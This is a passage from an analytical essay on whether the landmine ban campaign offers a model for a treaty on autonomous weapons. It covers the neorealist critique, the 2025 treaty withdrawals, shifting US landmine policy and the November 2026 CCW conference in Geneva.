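Rutherford's 1999 article also contains a counterexample. CCW members quickly agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons. He attributes this partly to many of the lasers still being under development, and he advises campaigners to choose weapons that armies do not yet rely on. If he is right, campaigners may sometimes be able to get a ban without leaving the consensus forums.

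### Did states give up anything they needed?

Neorealists argue that the treaty succeeded because most of the states that signed it could please campaigners while giving up almost nothing. Mines do not win wars, and most of these states faced no serious threat of invasion. The states that did need mines stayed out, so in this view the treaty changed little that mattered.

Rutherford's own figures from March 1999 support this. In the Middle East and North Africa, 12 of 17 states had not signed, nor had 21 of 35 in Asia and the Pacific. In the Americas, where few states feared their neighbours, only 2 of 35 had not signed. He also concedes the central point when he defends the treaty's lack of verification, writing that most signatories "give up nothing they need to defend themselves".

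Rutherford argues that neorealists cannot explain where the idea of a ban came from. He also disputes the claim that the treaty changed little. The number of states producing mines had fallen from 54 to 16, and eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years had signed and stopped. Outside the treaty, China and Russia had suspended exports, and the United States had capped its stockpile and promised to stop using mines by 2006 if it found alternatives.

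The fall in production is the better evidence, because it shows that some of the states that joined had something to give up. It doesn't refute the neorealists, since a country can stop making a weapon it no longer expects to use. Most of the big producers that signed were European, and they signed in the decade after the Cold War, when an invasion seemed unlikely. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to see what members did when the threat returned.

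### The withdrawals

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided that test. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. All five countries border Russia, and three also border its ally Belarus. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

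The neorealists would have predicted this. The timing of the original decisions also fits, since Finland and Poland did not finish joining until 2012. However, the strongest version of the objection, that members gave up only what they did not need, now looks doubtful. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines. They have to rebuild their arsenals, so they gave up something they later wanted. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, although its border is short and far from its main cities.

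Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Instead, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty during the war. The Landmine Monitor (2025) calls this unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not permit it. Ukraine was in effect claiming something close to the emergency exit that the United States had demanded in Oslo. Such a clause might have kept Ukraine within the rules, and perhaps Poland and Finland in the treaty. But the ban would then have had little effect, because members could have returned to mines in the wars where they are most likely to use them.

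Most members have stayed in the treaty. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, so even after the five departures it has 162 members, down from a peak of 166. Whatever their reasons for giving up mines, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles under the treaty, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield, according to 2026 Landmine Monitor figures cited by Global Rift.

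But casualties are rising again. Mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020 (MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026)). About 84% were civilians. The withdrawals cannot explain the increase, since the first took effect only in the last days of the year. Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. Clearance also slowed in 2025, and the monitors found new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine.

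Rutherford's claim about states outside the treaty has held up less well than his claim about producers. Russia suspended exports but still used mines widely in Ukraine. The United States dropped its 2006 goal and has changed its policy repeatedly since. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. In 2014 the Obama administration banned production and said it was looking for a way to join the treaty eventually, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. The first Trump administration allowed production and use again in 2020. Biden announced a ban everywhere except Korea in 2022, but in 2024 he approved a transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

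On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the renamed Department of War, rescinded the rules implementing Biden's landmine policy and ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that his aims included lifting the geographic limits on the mines' use. According to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, the United States now has no ban on using antipersonnel mines. The treaty's standard influenced administrations that wanted to move closer to it, but it did not bind later ones.

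## Does the landmine model fit autonomous weapons?

The people who made the Mine Ban Treaty disagreed about whether anyone could repeat their success. In December 1997, Ekos Research Associates surveyed participants at the signing in Ottawa for the Canadian government and received 201 responses, 45% of them from government representatives and 41% from NGOs. According to Rutherford, more than 92% were confident that the treaty would reduce landmine activity among its signatories. Most NGO delegates also thought the process would work for other disarmament issues, but officials were more likely to say that landmines had too many unique aspects. The later ban on cluster munitions supports the NGOs' view, although those weapons harm civilians in much the same way as mines. Autonomous weapons differ from mines in more ways, so they are a better test of whether the process works for other weapons.

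### From the landmine campaign to Stop Killer Robots

A group of NGOs formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013. Jody Williams co-founded it. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had earlier coordinated the Landmine Monitor. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, two of the five organisations that set up the Monitor, were also founding members of the campaign. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned, days before the CCW's review conference that November, that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

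The coalition wants new international law that keeps the use of force under human control. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any others that a person cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. The Mine Ban Treaty also bans only some of the weapons in its category, since it prohibits mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

*Disarming States* came out before this coalition existed, so other people have done most of the work comparing the two campaigns. Rutherford's own contribution is on the last page of his October 2000 article, where he suggests that NGOs target weapons "currently in development", because fewer governments would object and a ban would cost less to carry out.

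### The precedent for acting early

Rutherford's example of an early ban is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. Sweden and the Red Cross proposed it, and CCW members adopted it in Vienna in October 1995. Both of his articles give the date as September 1996, but his notes cite the conference's opening speech from 26 September 1995 and place the Vienna session between 25 September and 13 October 1995.

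The correct date makes the precedent more informative because CCW members banned blinding lasers during the same review that produced only restrictions on landmines in May 1996. The consensus rule applied in both cases, so it can't fully explain the different results. The attitude of the United States probably mattered more. During the talks, its government banned weapons designed to blind soldiers and cancelled a laser meant for M-16 rifles, partly because the Army could no longer justify it. The country most likely to object had therefore already given up the weapon. The protocol was also narrow. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

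Autonomous weapons were at a fairly similar stage when Stop Killer Robots began, but The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. By Rutherford's standard, much of the opportunity for an early ban has passed. Campaigners could still act early on particular types, such as weapons that search for individual people, if armies do not yet depend on them.

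### Comparing the conditions

Rutherford's articles point to six conditions that helped the landmine campaign. Autonomous weapons meet few of them:

| Condition | Landmines in 1997 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Survivors campaign in person | Autonomy is hard to identify as the cause of an injury |
| Doubtful military value | Some generals support a ban | High and probably rising value |
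| Easy definition | One kind of device | A way of operating many kinds of weapon |
| Forum without a veto | The Ottawa Process | The CCW decides by consensus |
| Leading state with a deadline | Canada allows 14 months | Several leading states, but no deadline that others cannot block |
| Tolerable cheating | Hidden mines threaten nobody's survival | Hidden use could matter in battle and is hard to detect |

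Landmine survivors could show what the weapon had done to them. Someone wounded by a drone usually can't tell whether an operator or a computer chose the target, and the wreckage may not show this either. So although campaigners can count drone victims, they can't easily count how many were hit because a computer chose the target.

A campaign may be able to succeed without victims to point to. Rutherford notes that the treaties on other weapons had different main themes: repugnance for biological weapons, proliferation for nuclear weapons and environmental threat for chemical weapons. The objection to letting a machine decide to kill someone is closest to repugnance, and it does not depend on the number of casualties. But both superpowers supported those three treaties, so the negotiators needed less public pressure.

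The comparison fits worst on military value. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that can find its own target keeps working. Autonomous systems can also react faster than people, and one soldier can direct many of them. The Red Cross's 1996 study found that landmines had limited military use, but a similar study of autonomous weapons would be unlikely to find the same. The United States, Russia and others with the technology do not want a treaty to constrain them, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

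Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than landmines. A drone that needs a person's approval for every attack may need none after a software change. Warships have for decades carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments want to give those up. A treaty would therefore have to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Rutherford writes that if the landmine campaign had tried to manage the use of mines instead of banning them, states would most likely not have signed within 14 months. He also complains that the CCW's mine protocol forbids "indiscriminate use" but then requires only "feasible precautions". Governments could similarly argue over what counts as meaningful human control.

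Cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons would be more tempting than cheating on the mine ban, and harder to detect. An army that secretly let its drones choose their own targets might win a battle, although the advantage would probably not threaten another country's survival. Inspectors would have to examine software, which the army could change after they left. Governments could require armies to record who approved each attack, but an army that broke the rules could also falsify its records.

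A forum without a veto and a leading state with a deadline don't depend on the type of weapon, because governments can supply both. Rutherford thought a ban needed someone like Axworthy, who could make decisions himself and get other states to follow. Some governments have taken on part of that role. In October 2026, Ireland led a group of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, that called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, says the group wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. But the group made its proposal within the CCW, where any member could block the timetable.

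### Can campaigners use the old arguments?

Beier (2011), in *Dangerous Terrain*, observes that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions both marked particular weapons as bad because they were inherently indiscriminate. This argument is weaker against autonomous weapons, since engineers can design them to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Supporters of a weapon that does this badly can promise better software, and if a weapon ever did it more reliably than soldiers do, the same argument would favour using it.

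Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue more broadly in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that Stop Killer Robots modelled its strategy on campaigns against weapons that only seemed similar, and that the strategy is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty. In a 2019 article, they had already urged campaigners to put human dignity first, because better technology cannot answer the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

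The coalition's demand for human control partly meets this criticism, because it applies to accurate weapons as well as inaccurate ones. The landmine campaigners' argument about commanders and proportionality also applies well to autonomous weapons, because a commander who releases a weapon that will choose its target hours later cannot know which civilians will be nearby. The problem is smaller if the weapon can operate only for a few minutes in a small area, so limits on time and area are an obvious subject for regulation.

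Campaigners also argue that governments can agree on new law even when they are hostile to one another. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says disarmament has succeeded "even during times of deep geopolitical adversity". He is right about the history. States adopted the CCW itself in October 1980, less than a year after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. But both superpowers took part in those talks, so the example supports negotiating with the great powers more than it supports Tegmark's advice to take the issue elsewhere.

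### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By 2026 a group of CCW experts had spent more than two years drafting a text on what an agreement might contain. In September the CCW's 128 members accepted a version of it as a non-binding framework, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' work. It also counted 130 states that had at some time expressed general support for a binding treaty. Automated Decision Research is Stop Killer Robots' monitoring project, but it names the states it counts, so others can check its figures.

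The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them were CCW members, they could have won a vote under the two-thirds rule that negotiators used for the landmine treaty in Oslo. Because the CCW works by consensus, they had to keep offering Russia and the United States something weaker.

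*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the two states blocked the rules. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening delegates had put the plan's main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand. Overnight this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

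At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told one another in the corridors. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, also told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

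The members now have two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus. Thöni called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. He said members should next work out which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which weapons states can regulate instead. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law found the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The change of verb probably matters less than the failure to settle whether the instrument will be binding. Delegates can still write a treaty under the new mandate, but any member can block its adoption.

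### Where to negotiate next

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all members. A modest rule could protect more civilians than a strict one if these countries would follow only the modest one. There is a precedent in the protocol on child soldiers, which the United States ratified after other states accepted a weaker rule. Negotiators also have a text to work from, which the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross called "an ideal basis" for negotiations in August 2026. Russia and the United States have been active in the discussions. Russia spoke more often than any other country at the March session, although it may have done so mainly to weaken the text.

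Staying would also force supporters to answer the objectors' arguments. The United States largely prefers to let each country set its own controls in line with humanitarian law, and the Pentagon has its own working group on autonomous weapons. A serious argument for this position is that existing law already requires an army to spare civilians and weigh the harm to them, whatever weapon it uses. A new treaty could also prevent an army from using a system more accurate than its soldiers, and it would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. But existing law does not specify how much human judgment an attack needs, and governments can relax their own controls whenever they like, as successive American administrations did with landmines.

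The CCW's record is the main reason to leave. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that CCW members had passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. They did adopt a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing up after a war. Another two years of talks would also do harm if armies come to rely on autonomous weapons in the meantime. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

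The UN General Assembly offers a way around the veto without leaving the UN. It can decide by vote, and it includes the 60 or so states that do not belong to the CCW. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed another by 156 to 5, with both the United States and Russia against. These resolutions called for more discussion, so some of the states that voted for them might not support a treaty. Still, 130 states, about two-thirds of the UN's membership, have expressed support for one. The Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban both came through the Assembly over the objections of some states. The great powers could argue for a weaker text, but they could not block its adoption on their own.

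In a separate process like Canada's, the host government could set the purpose and deadline before the talks began and let NGOs take part, as Canada and its allies did. Løvold wants states to pursue new rules outside the CCW, and The News International reports that some former military officials think governments should be prepared to consider a process outside the present UN framework.

Rutherford makes the best case for a treaty without the great powers. He argues that members gain a firm moral and political basis for criticising states that use the weapon. He also thinks that a widely accepted rule may eventually become customary law, which binds states that never signed. An autonomous weapons treaty could have practical effects sooner, because members could stop producing and exporting the prohibited systems and refuse to supply parts for them. France, Germany and Italy, which joined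 the call for a negotiating mandate, have large arms industries, so their membership would matter.

They are much less certain to sign a treaty outside the CCW. Brazil's joint statement in September, supported by 47 countries, called for negotiations "within the CCW" and a consensus outcome. Some of the states in the campaign's counts may therefore want a treaty only if the great powers help write it. The countries that left the landmine treaty because of Russia are also unlikely to give up a more useful weapon while Russia keeps it. A separate treaty would probably begin with the states that least need autonomous weapons, as neorealists say the landmine ban did.

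Governments that want a treaty do not have to choose a forum immediately. The states behind the landmine ban began to organise during the CCW talks. A similar group could prepare a text and find a host during the next two years. Russia and the United States would then know that blocking a treaty in Geneva might not prevent one elsewhere, which could give them a reason to compromise.
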